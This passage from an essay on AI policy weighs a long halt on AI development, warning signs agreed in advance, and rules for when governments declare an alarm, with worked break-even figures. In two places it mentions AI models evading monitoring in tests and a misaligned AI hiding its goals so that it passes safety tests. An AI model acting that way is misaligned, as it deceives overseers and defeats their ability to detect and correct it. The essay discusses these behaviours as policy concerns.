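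If the halt can't last, it may achieve little. With a 5% chance of collapse each year, it would have a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. Plan A treats a full shutdown as a serious option, one that might even be better than its own proposal, but raises this instability as a concern. Kokotajlo's team also discusses a version in which countries dismantle the chip industry. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would give its owner little advantage under Plan A, where everyone else has far more, but it might be decisive in a world that had stopped making chips.

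Without a plan for the extra decades, a long halt could simply postpone the same dangerous decision about what to build. Some supporters of a halt would use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that wiser people could make that decision. Kokotajlo thinks other changes, such as better public understanding and a rule that developers must prove their systems safe, might prepare the world as well.

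### Agreeing now on what would change our minds

Vitalik Buterin, in comments on Plan A that Mowshowitz quotes, says he doesn't know which of these beliefs is right. He would side with the plan's opponents if he were confident that AI is a normal technology, and would be closer to its authors if he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030. He proposes that the two camps agree now on which events would count as proof that something serious is happening, such as unemployment above 25% or a super-pandemic, and that enough of these events would make everyone much more open to a slowdown. Both camps could accept this, since optimists don't expect the events to happen and pessimists do.

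In the worked example, costly coordination gained 12 points over racing if AI was hard to control and lost 8.9 if it was easy, so it broke even at a 43% chance of a hard world. If countries instead coordinate only after agreed warning signs, the result depends on how reliable the signs are. Suppose they appear in time in half of hard worlds and falsely in a tenth of easy ones. The commitment then gains 6 points on average in a hard world and loses 0.89 in an easy one, so it breaks even at about a 13% chance of a hard world. Above about 57%, acting immediately is still better, because countries that wait for a sign fail to coordinate in time in half of hard worlds.

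The chosen signs must be more common in hard worlds than in easy ones. If they appeared in a tenth of both, the break-even point would go back to 43%. Mass unemployment is a poor choice because AI that works perfectly could cause it. Better signs would show that control is failing, such as models repeatedly evading monitoring in tests designed to catch them, or known containment methods that stop working on each new generation.

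#### Signs that come late, or that nobody accepts

The most dangerous failures may give no warning. A misaligned AI that conceals its goals, like the one Kokotajlo describes, would pass the tests, and its clean record would reassure people at the worst time. Conditional commitments work best against dangers that grow gradually and cause small accidents first. For dangers that come without warning, governments would have to treat a lack of evidence that a system is safe as a warning, which optimists will find much less acceptable.

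People may also dispute the signs. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts AI with nuclear missiles, which radar can detect in flight. It asks readers to imagine that the only evidence of a launch was a consensus among experts notorious for disagreeing. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would honor the commitment even if the signs were clear, because developers have already rushed past many supposed red lines.

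The rules for declaring an alarm can help when governments disagree about whether it is genuine. Suppose each government independently has a 70% chance of accepting a genuine alarm and a 10% chance of accepting a false one. If both must agree before a slowdown starts, they respond to 49% of genuine alarms and 1% of false ones. If either can start it, they respond to 91% of genuine alarms and 19% of false ones. It makes sense to let either government start a pause of a few months, because a mistake would be tolerable. A halt that could last decades should require both to agree.

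Governments can also make promises harder to ignore by passing the domestic laws now, with the limits suspended until the signs appear, and by having inspectors and test results in place beforehand. A future president could still refuse, as Trump did with the Iran deal, but would have to stop a process that had already begun, which is harder than failing to start one.
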